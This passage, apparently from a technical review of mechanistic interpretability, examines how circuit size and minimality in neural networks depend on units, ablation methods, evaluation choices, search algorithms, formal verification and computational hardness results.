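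Arora and colleagues also changed the scoring method from integrated gradients, which averages the slope at several points, to RelP. Integrated gradients still gave somewhat larger circuits for neurons than for features. RelP multiplies the change in a neuron's activation between the two sentences by the slope of the metric, calculated as if the model's nonlinear steps were fixed at their current values. It needs one backward pass, while their version of integrated gradients needed ten. With RelP, about 200 neurons gave near-perfect faithfulness and completeness, and the neuron circuits were about as small as the feature circuits.

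The scoring method seems to matter most for small units. Arora and colleagues scored edges between whole heads and MLP blocks on the benchmark of Mueller and colleagues. On Llama 3.1, RelP and plain EAP both had an average distance of 0.08 from the full model.

The 200 figure depends on several conventions. Arora and colleagues count a neuron separately at each word, so one neuron that matters at three words counts three times. They also test one kind of unit at a time, so in the neuron circuits the attention heads appear to run as normal and aren't counted. The sentences follow simple templates. The features came from one family of dictionaries, so better dictionaries might still give smaller circuits. But SAE features also did no better than neurons in a separate test in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark, which measures how well methods isolate a single concept inside a model.

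Counting edges gives a very different impression of circuit size for the same task. Starting from the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 edges to pass 80% faithfulness. They call this 10% of the candidates, although it is 20% of the 500,000 edges they give as the maximum. Two hundred neurons can have at most 19,900 connections between them, so the 200-neuron circuit and the 100,000-edge circuit must be different. Reporting only the 200 neurons leaves out how they connect.

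A published diagram may be even smaller than the full circuit. To study how instruction-tuned Llama names the capital of the state containing Dallas, Arora and colleagues kept all 257 neurons above a threshold, then drew the circuit using only 23 that had especially meaningful descriptions.

### What a count of features leaves out

An informal report on Gemma 9B describes an even smaller circuit, with fewer than 20 features and 95% faithfulness. The task was to predict the output of short Python programs that look up a key in a dictionary. Some of the programs fail because the key is missing. The researchers chose the features with a learned mask.

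This does not mean that Gemma needs a tenth as many parts as Llama. The researchers placed SAEs at only four points in the model, about ten layers apart, and restricted the residual stream to the chosen features at those points. They left every head and MLP block in between unchanged. The circuit shows which information has to pass through those four points but, as the researchers acknowledge, not how or when the model computes it. With a single SAE just before the output, a handful of features might be enough for almost any task, but they would explain very little.

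The count also leaves out the learned dictionary, which neuron circuits don't need. The SAEs that Arora and colleagues used for Llama have 32,768 features, eight times the 4,096 numbers in the activation. Each SAE needs about 268 million weights to turn activations into features and back. One SAE for the MLP output of each of the 32 layers adds up to 8.6 billion weights, slightly more than Llama itself has.

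An SAE's features add up to only an approximation of the activation, and the difference between the two is the reconstruction error. Discarded errors can accumulate over many layers and ruin the model's performance, so Marks and colleagues add the error back as an extra node, and Arora and colleagues do the same. A circuit can therefore include an error node if the node's score is high enough. The error node counts as one unit, although it is a list of 4,096 numbers that nobody can interpret.

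Error nodes can make a poor dictionary look better than a good one. Suppose a good dictionary splits a behaviour into ten features that each carry 9% of the effect, leaving 10% in the error node. A circuit that accounts for 90% of the effect then needs the error node and nine features, or ten nodes. If a poor dictionary's ten features carry only 2% each, leaving 80% in the error node, the error node and five features are enough, or six nodes. The second circuit is smaller because most of the effect is in the one node that can't be explained. The Gemma researchers avoided this by leaving error nodes out, which was easier with only four SAEs.

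### Testing the edges or testing their sources

Bayat Makou and colleagues distinguish two ways to test a list of edges, edge-level and source-level evaluation. Edge-level evaluation lets only the listed edges carry their normal signal. If a component has at least one listed outgoing edge, source-level evaluation lets all of its outgoing edges carry their normal signal. According to Bayat Makou and colleagues, most circuit studies use source-level evaluation or something equivalent.

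The three edges of the invented circuit start at the initial encoding, the third-layer head and the ninth-layer head, which have 445, 335 and 113 outgoing edges respectively. A source-level test runs all 893 of these edges, so it covers 2.7% of the graph, whereas the three edges alone make up 0.009%. If the circuit passes, the result applies to the 893 edges as a set.

Bayat Makou and colleagues measured the difference on the copying task they gave to five Pythia models. They ran ACDC separately on words from four frequency bands and on a mixed sample, and called the edges it selected in all five cases the universal core. Using the core alone, the largest model gave the right word about 12% of the time at edge level and about 97% of the time at source level, a gap of 85 percentage points. The gap was smallest in the smallest model, at 22 points.

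The core's 97% is higher than the 88% average for that model's complete circuits at edge level, even though the core is only part of those circuits. Most of the edges missing from the core were outgoing edges of components it already contained, or could be replaced by such edges, and the source-level test restored those outgoing edges.

The paper's abstract describes this as inflating apparent faithfulness, and its list of findings says that source-level evaluation inflates circuit accuracy by up to 85 points. That figure holds for the core but can't hold for the complete circuits. In the four larger models, the complete circuits were already right 88–96% of the time on average at edge level, so they could gain at most 12 points. The large gaps appear when the list of edges is incomplete, which is when it is most important for a test to show that the circuit fails.

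This also undermines any search for a small circuit. If a head has 20 useful outgoing edges, a researcher who uses source-level evaluation can delete 19 of them from the list without changing the score, because the test still runs all 20. A performance target therefore limits how many components can be removed, but has almost no effect on how many edges can be.

For a circuit stated as a set of heads, the right test keeps all their outgoing edges, and the weighted edge count is the right measure of its size. Problems arise when a circuit is stated in one unit but tested in another. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as 26 heads with particular connections between them but tested it by ablating the other heads, and it recovered 87% of the logit difference. When other researchers later ablated every edge outside the circuit, it recovered nearly 150%. Removing the extra edges raised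 the score in this case but took the circuit further from the full model.

### What replaces the removed signal

The size of a circuit also depends on what the rest of the model receives in place of the removed signals. Besides zeros (zero ablation) and averages (mean ablation), there are three common choices:

- Resample ablation uses the activation on another input, drawn at random from the same task.
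- Counterfactual ablation uses the activation on a matched corrupted input, such as the sentence with Sally in it. Some researchers, including Bayat Makou and colleagues, call this resample ablation too.
- Optimal ablation uses a constant that researchers train to do as little damage as possible.

These methods remove different information. The next word in every sentence about Mary and John should be a name, so a component that signals "the next word is a name" may have nearly the same activation on all of them. Replacing that activation with its average over those sentences, or with its value on another one, changes almost nothing, so a search drops the component. But setting the activation to zero removes the signal, so a search keeps the component. Zero ablation therefore tends to give a larger circuit, which covers both predicting that a name comes next and selecting the right one, while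 the other methods find a circuit only for selecting the name.

The corrupted input similarly narrows the task. Mueller and colleagues point out that if the corrupted input swaps in a random name, the circuit only has to account for the model's preference for the right name over a random one.

A good search algorithm can score poorly if the correct circuit was defined using a different removal method. Conmy and colleagues tested ACDC and two other algorithms on two small transformers compiled from known programs. They defined the correct circuits as the edges needed under zero ablation, but the algorithms searched by patching in activations from other inputs. Some of the information the programs needed was the same on every input, so patching left it intact and the algorithms dropped edges that belonged to the defined circuits. After other researchers redefined the correct circuits to match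 the search and changed two of the algorithms to ablate edges instead of whole components, all three recovered the circuits perfectly.

### Separating lost information from misleading information

Li and Janson argued in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) that the older methods exaggerate how much a component matters. Ablation deletes the information the component carried, but the replacement value can also give the rest of the model false information, which they call spoofing. For example, if a head normally signals that John appears twice, a value from another sentence might signal that Mary does. The model then does worse than it would with no signal.

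Li and Janson wanted to measure the deletion and keep the spoofing as small as possible. For a component A, they look for the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average loss when A is fixed at a,

where the loss measures how far the predictions move from the full model's. No replacement chosen without looking at the input can do better on average. Suppose that four possible replacements give average losses of 0.05, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.45. Drawing one at random gives 0.20 on average, while always using the best gives 0.05. Both remove all information about the input, so the extra 0.15 must come from spoofing.

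They compared the methods on each head and MLP block of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about two names. For the median component, the loss under optimal ablation was 11% of the loss under zero ablation, 18% of that under resample ablation, 33% of that under mean ablation and 89% of that under counterfactual ablation. The table applies these ratios to an invented component, with a threshold of 0.01.

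| Ablation | Increase in loss | Kept? |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 0.0020 | No |
| Counterfactual | 0.0022 | No |
| Mean | 0.0061 | No |
| Resample | 0.0113 | Yes |
| Zero | 0.0180 | Yes |

Whole circuits show the same pattern. When Li and Janson searched for the best circuit of 1,000 edges, the loss with optimal ablation was 32% lower than with counterfactual ablation, 62% lower than with mean ablation and 88% lower than with resample ablation. The gaps were larger for smaller circuits, so a search using optimal ablation can reach a given loss with fewer edges.

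The method of removal also affects whether an existing circuit seems close to the best for its size. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit Li and Janson found with as many edges as the hand-made one for the two-names task had a loss 29% lower than the hand-made circuit's. Under the other methods, circuits with fewer edges than the hand-made one had losses 84–85% lower. Li and Janson take this as evidence for optimal ablation, since the people who made the circuit studied the model closely and probably found the important parts. But this argument assumes that the hand-made circuit contains the important parts, which is what a test of the circuit is meant to find out.

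The trained constants can carry information about the task, such as the fact that a name comes next, even though they carry none about the particular sentence. GPT-2 small has 156 heads and MLP blocks, each with an output of 768 numbers, so a search could adjust up to about 120,000 values that the edge count omits. Some of the apparent saving in edges may come from those values.

### Later tests

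Arad and colleagues (2025) include results for circuits that EAP found using three kinds of ablation. The table gives the circuits' CMD (lower is better) on three pairings of model and task. The last column gives the AUROC (higher is better) on the model with a known circuit.

| Ablation used in the search | Two names, GPT-2 small | Two names, Qwen-2.5 | Multiple choice, Qwen-2.5 | Known circuit |
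|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Mean | 0.29 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.78 |
| Optimal | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual ablation scored best in all three CMD comparisons, by a wide margin in GPT-2 small. But the benchmark used counterfactual ablation to test every circuit, which favours a search that used it too. On the known circuit, where the score depends only on how well the search ranks the edges, counterfactual ablation came last by a small margin. So these results don't show which method is best, but they suggest using the same method for the search and the test.

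Bayat Makou and colleagues showed in 2026 that circuits found with one ablation method can perform much worse under another. They found their Pythia circuits with counterfactual ablation, and under the same ablation the circuits averaged 88–96% accuracy in the four larger models. With the same edges, accuracy was only 14–68% across all five models under mean ablation, and it fell to near chance in the larger ones under zero ablation. The claim that under 3% of the largest model's edges are enough for copying is therefore true only for counterfactual ablation. They didn't repeat the search with the other methods, so nobody knows how many edges those would require.

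Changing the method may affect comparisons between units less than it affects the size of any one circuit. Arora and colleagues repeated part of their study with zero ablation, scoring the neurons without paired sentences. The inner activations of the MLP blocks still gave the smallest circuits, and RelP still did better than integrated gradients.

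## Four definitions of a minimal circuit and the algorithms that reach them

The unit and ablation method determine how to count a circuit's components, but not which of them are unnecessary. Some components can only be removed together with others. Even if no component can be removed, a different circuit might perform the same task with fewer components.

In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) distinguish four definitions of a minimal circuit, each stricter than the one before. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) introduced the weakest of the four in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*.

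All four definitions need a yes-or-no test of faithfulness, such as whether the KL divergence from the full model is below 0.1. The full model always passes, and the definitions are only useful if the empty circuit fails. A circuit that passes is:

- quasi-minimal if it has at least one component whose removal makes it fail,
- locally minimal if removing any single component makes it fail,
- subset-minimal if no smaller circuit made from its own components passes,
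- cardinally minimal if no circuit anywhere in the model passes with fewer components.

Quasi-minimality is a very weak requirement. A circuit with one essential component and 10,000 useless ones meets it.

### A network with six components

Hadad and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a tiny network that has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1. It combines the outputs of six components using exclusive or (XOR, written ⊕), which gives 1 if an odd number of the values are 1 and 0 otherwise. Any value combined with itself therefore cancels to 0, and combining a value with 0 leaves it unchanged. The components are

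v₁ = x₂, v₂ = v₃ = x₁, v₄ = v₅ = x₁ ⊕ x₂, v₆ = 0.

In the full network, v₂ cancels v₃ and v₄ cancels v₅, so the output is x₂. A circuit passes the test only if it also outputs x₂ for all four combinations of inputs. Removed components contribute 0.

| Circuit | Output after removing one component | Output after removing more | Strictest definition met |
|---|---|---|---|
| {v₁, v₂, v₃, v₄, v₅} | Without v₁: 0. Without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄ or v₅: x₁ | Without v₄ and v₅: x₂, which passes | Locally minimal |
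| {v₁, v₂, v₃} | Without v₁: 0. Without v₂ or v₃: x₁ ⊕ x₂ | Without v₂ and v₃: x₂, which passes | Locally minimal |
| {v₂, v₄} | Without v₂: x₁ ⊕ x₂. Without v₄: x₁ | Without both: 0 | Subset-minimal |
| {v₁} | Without v₁: 0 | None left to remove | Cardinally minimal |

The paper presents the first circuit as only quasi-minimal. But removing any one component breaks it, so it is locally minimal by the paper's definition. The full network is a better example of a circuit that is only quasi-minimal, because removing v₁ breaks it but removing v₆ does not.

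Sixteen of the network's 64 possible circuits pass the test. All 16 are quasi-minimal, the eight without v₆ are locally minimal, five are subset-minimal and only {v₁} is cardinally minimal. If a researcher reported a "minimal" circuit of this network without giving the definition, it could have anywhere from one to six components.

### Three ways to search

The simplest search is a greedy pass, which works through the full model like ACDC but deletes a component only if the remaining circuit still passes the test. ACDC has no fixed test for the whole circuit, so the guarantees below don't apply to it directly.

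A single pass can keep a component that later becomes removable. Suppose three components add 0.6, −0.4 and 3.0 to a model's logit difference, for a total of 3.2, and a circuit passes if it is within 0.5 of that total. A greedy pass then goes as follows:

1. Without the first component the score is 2.6, which is 0.6 too low, so the search keeps it.
2. Without the second the score is 3.6, which is only 0.4 too high, so the search deletes it.
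3. Without the third the score is 0.6, so the search keeps it.

With the second component gone, removing the first would give 3.0, which passes, so a second pass would delete it. Repeating the pass until it deletes nothing more guarantees a locally minimal circuit.

Binary search is much faster but guarantees less. It puts the components in some order and removes the first half. If the remaining circuit passes, it removes more, and if not, it removes fewer. It stops when the circuit passes without the first m components but fails without the first m + 1. Removing component m + 1 from the circuit that passed would make it fail, so that circuit is quasi-minimal.

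| Search | Guarantee | Checks for n components | Checks for 32,491 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary search | Quasi-minimal | About log₂ n | 15 |
| One greedy pass | Passes through a quasi-minimal circuit | n | 32,491 |
| Repeated greedy passes | Locally minimal | Up to n(n + 1)/2 | Up to about 528 million |

The last column uses the number of edges in GPT-2 small. The worst case for repeated passes is that each pass deletes only one component. The guarantee for a single pass is oddly worded because later deletions can make it possible to remove any of the components the pass kept, so the circuit it returns may not be quasi-minimal.

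A stronger guarantee does not always produce a smaller circuit. In the XOR network, a greedy pass deletes only v₆, whatever order it follows, and further passes delete nothing more. This leaves five components, although one would be enough. Binary search finds {v₁, v₂, v₃} in two checks if it starts removing from v₆ and works down, but it returns all six if it starts from v₁.

The order therefore matters, and Adolfi and colleagues suggest using weights and gradients to steer binary search towards smaller circuits. If the order runs from lowest to highest importance score, this is a search for the smallest top-k circuit that meets a performance target. The search may miss that circuit if faithfulness rises and falls several times as the circuit grows.

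### When adding a component breaks the circuit

The greedy search gets stuck in the XOR network because a circuit can pass while a larger circuit containing it fails. For example, {v₁} passes, but {v₁, v₂} outputs x₁ ⊕ x₂ and fails. Hadad and colleagues call a test monotonic if adding components to a circuit that passes never makes it fail.

If the test is monotonic, a single greedy pass returns a subset-minimal circuit. Suppose the final circuit C contained a smaller circuit C′ that passes, and take any component in C but not in C′. When the search tried removing that component, the remaining circuit still contained C′. By monotonicity it passed, so the search would have deleted the component, which contradicts the component being in C.

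A monotonic test also makes minimality much easier to check. If no single edge can be removed, no group of edges can be removed either, so showing that a 13-edge circuit is subset-minimal takes only 13 checks instead of one for each of its thousands of subsets.

Components that work against a behaviour violate monotonicity. In the three-component example, the third component passes alone with a score of 3.0, but adding the second lowers the score to 2.6 and the circuit fails. Dropping the upper limit and requiring only 90% of the full score, or 2.88, would not change either result. The heads in GPT-2 small that lower the logit of the correct name could have the same effect on a circuit for predicting that name.

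A locally minimal circuit can be arbitrarily many times larger than the smallest one. Hadad and colleagues show this with a network that has three hidden units, each of which passes on an input x between 0 and 1. The network outputs the first unit minus the second plus the third, which is x. Removing any one unit changes the output to 0 or 2x, but removing the first two together leaves it at x. The network can be extended with any number of such cancelling pairs. With 100 pairs, a greedy search can keep all 201 hidden units, although one would be enough.

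They also show how to make a test monotonic by requiring the circuit to match the model for every input in some region and every replacement value that the removed components could take. Adding a component to the circuit restores its normal value, so if the test already covered that value as a possible replacement, the larger circuit must pass too.

This argument holds only if the inputs that supply the replacement values include every input on which the circuit has to work, and if the test allows any combination of these values, even from different inputs.

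The second condition is easy to overlook. Suppose all the replacement values in the three-unit network come from a single other input, z. The third unit passes alone, because the first two contribute z − z = 0. But adding the first unit to the circuit gives x − z + x, which fails, so the test is not monotonic. If the first two units could take values from different inputs, they would no longer cancel, and the third unit alone would fail. The test would then be monotonic, but only all three units together would pass. In this example, the stricter test that guarantees subset-minimality also triples the size of the smallest circuit.

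### Blocking sets and a lower limit on size

Even with a monotonic test, a subset-minimal circuit may not be the smallest. Suppose a behaviour needs component a, and also needs either b or both c and d. A greedy pass that tries b first deletes it and returns {a, c, d}, which is subset-minimal but larger than the smallest circuit, {a, b}.

One can find the smallest circuit by looking for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes the full model fail the test. If the test is monotonic, adding components to a passing circuit never makes it fail. Every passing circuit must then include at least one member of every blocking set. If a passing circuit had no members of some blocking set, the model would still contain that whole circuit after the set was removed, so it would pass, which contradicts the definition of a blocking set.

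In the example, {a}, {b, c} and {b, d} are blocking sets. A hitting set contains at least one member of each set in a list. The smallest one here is {a, b}. Hadad and colleagues prove that with a monotonic test, the smallest hitting set for all the blocking sets is a cardinally minimal circuit.

Their algorithm can stop before it finds every blocking set. It starts with single components, then tries pairs, then triples, and computes the smallest hitting set after each round. In the example, the first round finds only {a}. The hitting set {a} fails the test, but it proves that any circuit needs at least one component. The second round finds the two pairs, and the new hitting set {a, b} passes.

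Each round gives a lower limit on the size of the smallest circuit, since every circuit that passes must include at least one component from each blocking set found so far. If the round's hitting set passes the test, it is the smallest possible circuit. If it fails, the limit still shows how far a known circuit could be from the smallest size. For example, if every passing circuit needs at least 12 components, a 14-component circuit has at most two more than necessary.

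Finding the smallest hitting set is hard in general, but existing software often does it quickly. Testing the candidate blocking sets usually takes longer. A model with 34 components has up to 6,579 sets of one, two or three components to test, while GPT-2 small has about 5.7 trillion sets of exactly three edges.

### Circuits with a proof of faithfulness

Most circuit studies test faithfulness on a sample of inputs, and a circuit that matches the model on those inputs may fail on slightly different ones. Hadad and colleagues instead use verification software called α,β-CROWN, which can prove that a network's output stays within given limits for every input in a region. They join the full model and the circuit into one network that reads the same image, and ask the verifier to prove that

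|f_C(z) − f_G(z)| ≤ δ for every image z within ε of the original.

Here f_C and f_G are the logits that the circuit and the model give to the correct class, δ is the tolerance, and ε is the most that any pixel value may change. A circuit is called robust if it meets this condition.

They tested four small vision networks and treated either neurons or image filters as components. Three of the networks used images from MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small photographs) and GTSRB (German traffic signs). The fourth, TaxiNet, predicts control values for a taxiing aircraft from pictures of the runway. For each batch of three images, they ran a greedy pass once with a test on the images (sampled) and once with the verifier (certified). Both runs set removed components to zero.

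| Network | Components | Size, sampled | Size, certified | Sampled circuits that are robust | Time, sampled | Time, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 34 | 12.6 | 15.8 | 19% | 0.31 s | 612 s |
| CIFAR-10 | 72 | 16.5 | 19.2 | 47% | 0.23 s | 2,971 s |
| GTSRB | 48 | 28.9 | 29.6 | 28% | 0.11 s | 991 s |
| TaxiNet | 8 | 5.8 | 6.8 | 10% | 0.01 s | 180 s |

(The paper's own list gives 31 components for MNIST, but the layers of 13, 11 and 10 neurons add up to 34, the number it uses elsewhere.)

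All the certified circuits are robust because the search never accepts a deletion that breaks the condition. The more informative results are how often the sampled circuits fail and how few extra neurons are needed to prevent this. On MNIST, certified circuits have about a quarter more neurons than sampled ones. On average, they include 4.1 neurons that the sampled circuits lack and omit only 0.8 of those the sampled circuits have. However, the certified search takes about 2,000 times as long.

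The size of a certified circuit still depends on choices the researcher makes. Raising ε from 0.005 to 0.05 increases the average MNIST circuit from 14.5 neurons to 28.8, or 85% of the network. Lowering the tolerance δ from 3.0 to 0.5 increases the size from 12.3 to 22.0. If the circuit only has to preserve half of the correct class's lead over the runner-up, 12.0 neurons are enough.

A greedy search can also return a circuit larger than the smallest one that passes its test. For images of a roundabout sign, the sampled circuit had 35 filters and the certified one had 26. The certified circuit also passes the sampled test, because the region the verifier covers includes the original images. The sampled search therefore returned at least nine more filters than its test required.

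In a second experiment, Hadad and colleagues kept the original image fixed and varied the values that replace the removed components. They required the circuit to work with every set of replacement activations produced by images within ε of the original. For MNIST, the certified circuits had 17.0 neurons. Circuits found with zero ablation had 20.0 neurons and met this requirement 58% of the time, and those found with mean ablation had 19.2 and met it 56% of the time.

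The certified circuits can be smaller because the replacement values come from nearly the same image, so a "removed" neuron still carries most of its normal signal. If ε were zero, every neuron would keep its exact value and the empty circuit would pass. The circuits grow from 11.3 neurons at ε = 0.005 to 23.2 at ε = 0.05. This test measures which neurons must be protected from small disturbances, whereas ablation in most circuit studies measures which neurons carry the information a behaviour needs.

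The same concern applies to the experiment on minimality, which required circuits to withstand both kinds of change on 50 MNIST images. In one case the search returned an empty circuit, which the researchers excluded. Binary search was fastest but returned the largest circuits. The greedy pass returned smaller ones, and the blocking-set method, which tested sets of up to three neurons, was slowest.

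No circuit was smaller than the lower limit from the blocking sets, and some greedy circuits matched it. Some of the hitting sets also passed the test. If the test is monotonic, these circuits are the smallest possible. But the proof of monotonicity requires that the replacement values can be combined freely, which isn't guaranteed here because they came from one altered image at a time.

### What carries over to language models

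The four definitions and the search algorithms work with any fixed yes-or-no test, so researchers can apply them to language models. The certificates are much harder to extend to those models. Verification software can handle moderately large image networks, but Hadad and colleagues describe transformers as a major remaining challenge.

Even a verifier that worked on transformers would probably be too slow for a search over edges. The certified search on MNIST took about 18 seconds per neuron on a network of 34 neurons. At 18 seconds per edge, one greedy pass over the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take nearly a week, and each check would take far longer on a model that size.

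It is also unclear what region of inputs a certificate for text should cover. Changing every pixel of an image slightly gives another image that looks the same, but there is no text halfway between "Mary" and "John". A verifier could vary the numbers that encode each word, but most of the values it covered wouldn't correspond to any sentence.

The guarantee of subset-minimality doesn't carry over to language models either, because the usual tests on them aren't monotonic. Wu and Barez saw faithfulness rise and fall repeatedly as they added edges to circuits for single exam questions. A greedy search on such a test can guarantee local minimality if it repeats its passes, but it may keep groups of edges that could be removed together.

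### Which circuit problems are hard

Adolfi and colleagues study the problem of finding small circuits in multilayer perceptrons. They treat each neuron as a component and, in most versions of the problem, set removed neurons to zero. They prove that for many versions, no efficient algorithm works on every network, under standard assumptions in computer science. This limits how far better algorithms can close the gap between locally minimal circuits and the smallest one.

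An algorithm is efficient here if it runs in polynomial time, meaning no slower than some fixed power of the network's size. No one has found an efficient algorithm for any NP-hard problem, and most researchers believe that none exists. A problem is NP-complete if it is NP-hard and a proposed solution can be checked in polynomial time.

Finding a circuit of at most u neurons that gives the same output as the full network on one input is NP-complete. A proposed circuit is easy to check by running it, but there may be no fast way to find one. If the circuit has to match the network on every possible input, even checking a proposed circuit is hard, and the problem belongs to Σ₂ᵖ, a class believed to contain harder problems than NP does.

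| Task | For one input | For every possible input |
|---|---|---|
| Find a faithful circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of at most u neurons | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find a subset-minimal circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal circuit of any size | Polynomial time | Unknown |
| Find at most u neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete | NP-hard |
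| Count the faithful circuits | #P-complete | #P-hard |

The fifth task is finding a small blocking set, so the method of Hadad and colleagues replaces one hard problem with two others. It works when small blocking sets are enough. The last row covers counting problems, which are at least as hard as NP-complete ones. Adolfi and colleagues included them because a search would be more likely to find a good circuit if such circuits were common, but counting them is also hard.

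Finding a circuit for one input is an NP-complete problem, so researchers could quickly translate it into a logical formula and use existing solvers, which often do well in practice. Finding a circuit for every input probably has no such fast translation. Adolfi and colleagues argue that this difference partly explains why circuits that match a model on the tested inputs often fail on others. The sampled MNIST circuits fail in this way, although testing on only three images could produce such failures even if the search were easy.

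The problem remains hard when restricted to shallow networks or small circuits. A researcher who tested every set of ten neurons among 1,000 would have to check about 2.6 × 10²³ sets, and each additional neuron in the circuit would multiply that number by nearly 100. Adolfi and colleagues show that there is unlikely to be an algorithm whose running time grows steeply with the size of the circuit but only moderately with the size of the network, even if the depth, the largest weight and the numbers of inputs and outputs are also small.

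Settling for an approximate answer doesn't help much either. The results rule out efficient algorithms that always come within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest circuit, and algorithms that can get within any chosen percentage of its size given enough time. They also rule out three kinds of algorithm that may occasionally fail or run slowly. They don't rule out, for example, an algorithm that always finds a circuit at most twice the smallest size.

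Quasi-minimal circuits avoid the difficulty because their definition requires so little. The full network passes the test and the empty circuit fails, so removing neurons one at a time, in any order, must at some point turn a passing circuit into a failing one. Binary search finds such a point in about log₂ n checks, and for a single input each check is one run of the circuit. The search doesn't need to test combinations of the remaining neurons, but as a result it doesn't show whether those neurons are necessary.

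All these hardness results are worst-case results, showing that no efficient method succeeds on every network. A trained network might still have a structure that makes its circuits easier to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the experimental evidence so far suggests otherwise. Their results also apply to some extent to searches for circuits made of individual neurons in transformers, because transformers' MLP blocks are multilayer perceptrons.

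## Testing for unnecessary components and comparing with chance

Finding the smallest circuit is usually infeasible, so most researchers instead check a circuit they already have. Some remove its components and measure what changes, and others compare it with random circuits. A circuit can pass either kind of check and still contain many unnecessary components.

### Removing a head along with its substitutes

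Wang and colleagues tested each of the 26 attention heads in their circuit for sentences about Mary and John. Write F for the average logit difference when everything outside a given set of heads is ablated, and C \ K for the circuit C without the heads in K. A head v belongs in the circuit if, for some set K of the circuit's other heads, the score

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is high. In practice, one removes K, then removes v as well, and measures how much the second removal changes the logit difference. (The formula in the paper's main text has a misprint, but a figure caption gives it correctly.)

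The criterion needs K because heads can back each other up. When either of two heads is enough to produce the behaviour, a test without K would make both look unnecessary. If K contains the first head, removing the second destroys the behaviour, so the second head gets a high score. Local minimality would require dropping one of the two. Wang and colleagues wanted their circuit to include every head the model uses, including backups, so they needed a test that both heads could pass.

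The table shows seven of the 26 results. Name mover heads copy the correct name to the output, and negative heads lower its logit. Duplicate-token and induction heads help detect that a name has appeared twice.

| Head (layer.number) | Role | Heads in K | Logit difference without K | Without K and this head | Score, as a share of 3.56 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Duplicate token | The other two duplicate-token heads | 1.90 | 0.60 | 37% |
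| 5.5 | Induction | The other three induction heads | 2.12 | 0.97 | 32% |
| 5.9 | Induction | The two negative heads | 4.07 | 3.33 | 21% |
| 9.9 | Name mover | None | 2.62 | 2.26 | 10% |
| 9.6 | Name mover | The other two name movers | 1.91 | 2.11 | 6% |
| 10.1 | Backup name mover | The name movers and some other backups | 1.49 | 1.37 | 3% |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | The name movers and negative heads | 0.45 | 0.41 | 1% |

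All 26 heads score at least 1% of the full model's logit difference, and head 0.1 has the highest score. The five heads below 5% are all backups. Wang and colleagues conclude that they included no irrelevant heads, though they concede that some contribute very little.

Head 9.6 is supposed to help the model name Mary, but once the other two name movers are gone, removing it raises the logit difference. It still passes the test because the score ignores the direction of the change. The two negative heads pass for the same reason, since removing them also raises the logit difference. A high score therefore shows that a head affects the behaviour, but not that it helps.

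The lowest scores also deserve some caution. The intact circuit's logit difference, with K empty, is 2.62 in the table but 3.10 in the main text. The paper doesn't explain this gap, which is larger than the scores of 15 of the 26 heads. The gap may cancel out in a subtraction between two numbers from the same table, but a difference of 0.04 is hard to trust without a margin of error.

### The freedom to choose K

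For each head, K can be any subset of the other 25 heads in the circuit, which gives 2^25, or about 34 million, possible choices. The head passes if at least one choice gives a high score, so to show that it fails, a researcher would have to rule out all of them. In practice, researchers can hardly ever use the criterion to reject a head, especially as Wang and colleagues don't define how high a score has to be.

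Anyone who tries enough sets will probably find one that works. If a head has no effect and the random error in the measured scores has a standard deviation of 0.02, a single choice of K has about a 7.5% chance of giving a score of at least 1% of 3.56. With 20 choices and independent errors, the chance that at least one does so is about 79%. Errors measured on the same sentences wouldn't be independent, which would lower that figure. Removing half of a circuit also puts the rest in an unusual state, where a head that normally does nothing for the task might have a real effect.

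Wang and colleagues' choices of K don't look like the result of a long search. For 22 of the 26 heads, K consists of the heads one would try first, which are those with the same role or, for backups, the name movers and other backups. The objection carries more weight for the other four, where K includes the negative heads, and Wang and colleagues write that some heads needed "a more careful choice". Among these four, head 5.9 has a score of 21%, far too high to dismiss as noise, while two of the others are backups that score 1%.

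The backups raise a further doubt, because all eight pass the test even though others could apparently have replaced them. Wang and colleagues chose these eight with a cut-off they call arbitrary, and they report that the exact choice makes little difference to the circuit's behaviour.

Niels and Iván, who studied these criteria during a research programme in the winter of 2023–24, constructed an example in which the test gives a plainly wrong answer. One node, A, performs the task by itself. Two others always output −1 and +1, so they cancel when both are present and ruin the result when only one is. Take the circuit made of A and the −1 node, which fails the task completely:

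- The −1 node passes, because removing it raises performance from 0 to 1.
- A passes if K contains the −1 node, because removing A then lowers performance from 1 to 0.

The circuit therefore counts as minimal, although half of it only does harm. The circuit with all three nodes also counts as minimal, because removing either half of the cancelling pair breaks it. But if a researcher treats the pair as a single component, removing it changes nothing, so the pair fails the test. Dividing a useless component in two can therefore make both halves look necessary.

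Niels and Iván conclude that researchers should score every group of components, not only single ones. That would detect the cancelling pair, but the 26-head circuit has about 67 million groups, each with its own choices of K.

### Comparing each edge with an added one

A score of 1% would mean more if one knew how high irrelevant heads usually score. Shi and colleagues criticise Wang and colleagues for not making any such comparison, and their own test of minimality supplies one. It works on edges:

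1. Remove one edge from the circuit and measure the absolute change in the task score, averaged over the dataset.
2. Restore the edge and add a random path from the model's input to its output, with at least one edge that the circuit lacks. Shi and colleagues call the result an inflated circuit.
3. Pick one of the new edges at random, remove it, and measure the change in the same way.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with new random paths, 10,000 times for GPT-2 small and 1,000 times for smaller models.
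5. Count how many of the added edges had a smaller effect than the real one. The null hypothesis is that a real edge beats more than 90% of them. If the count is too low for chance to explain, the edge is unnecessary.
6. Do this for every edge in the circuit, and divide the usual 5% significance level by the number of edges (the Bonferroni correction). One unnecessary edge is enough for the circuit to fail.

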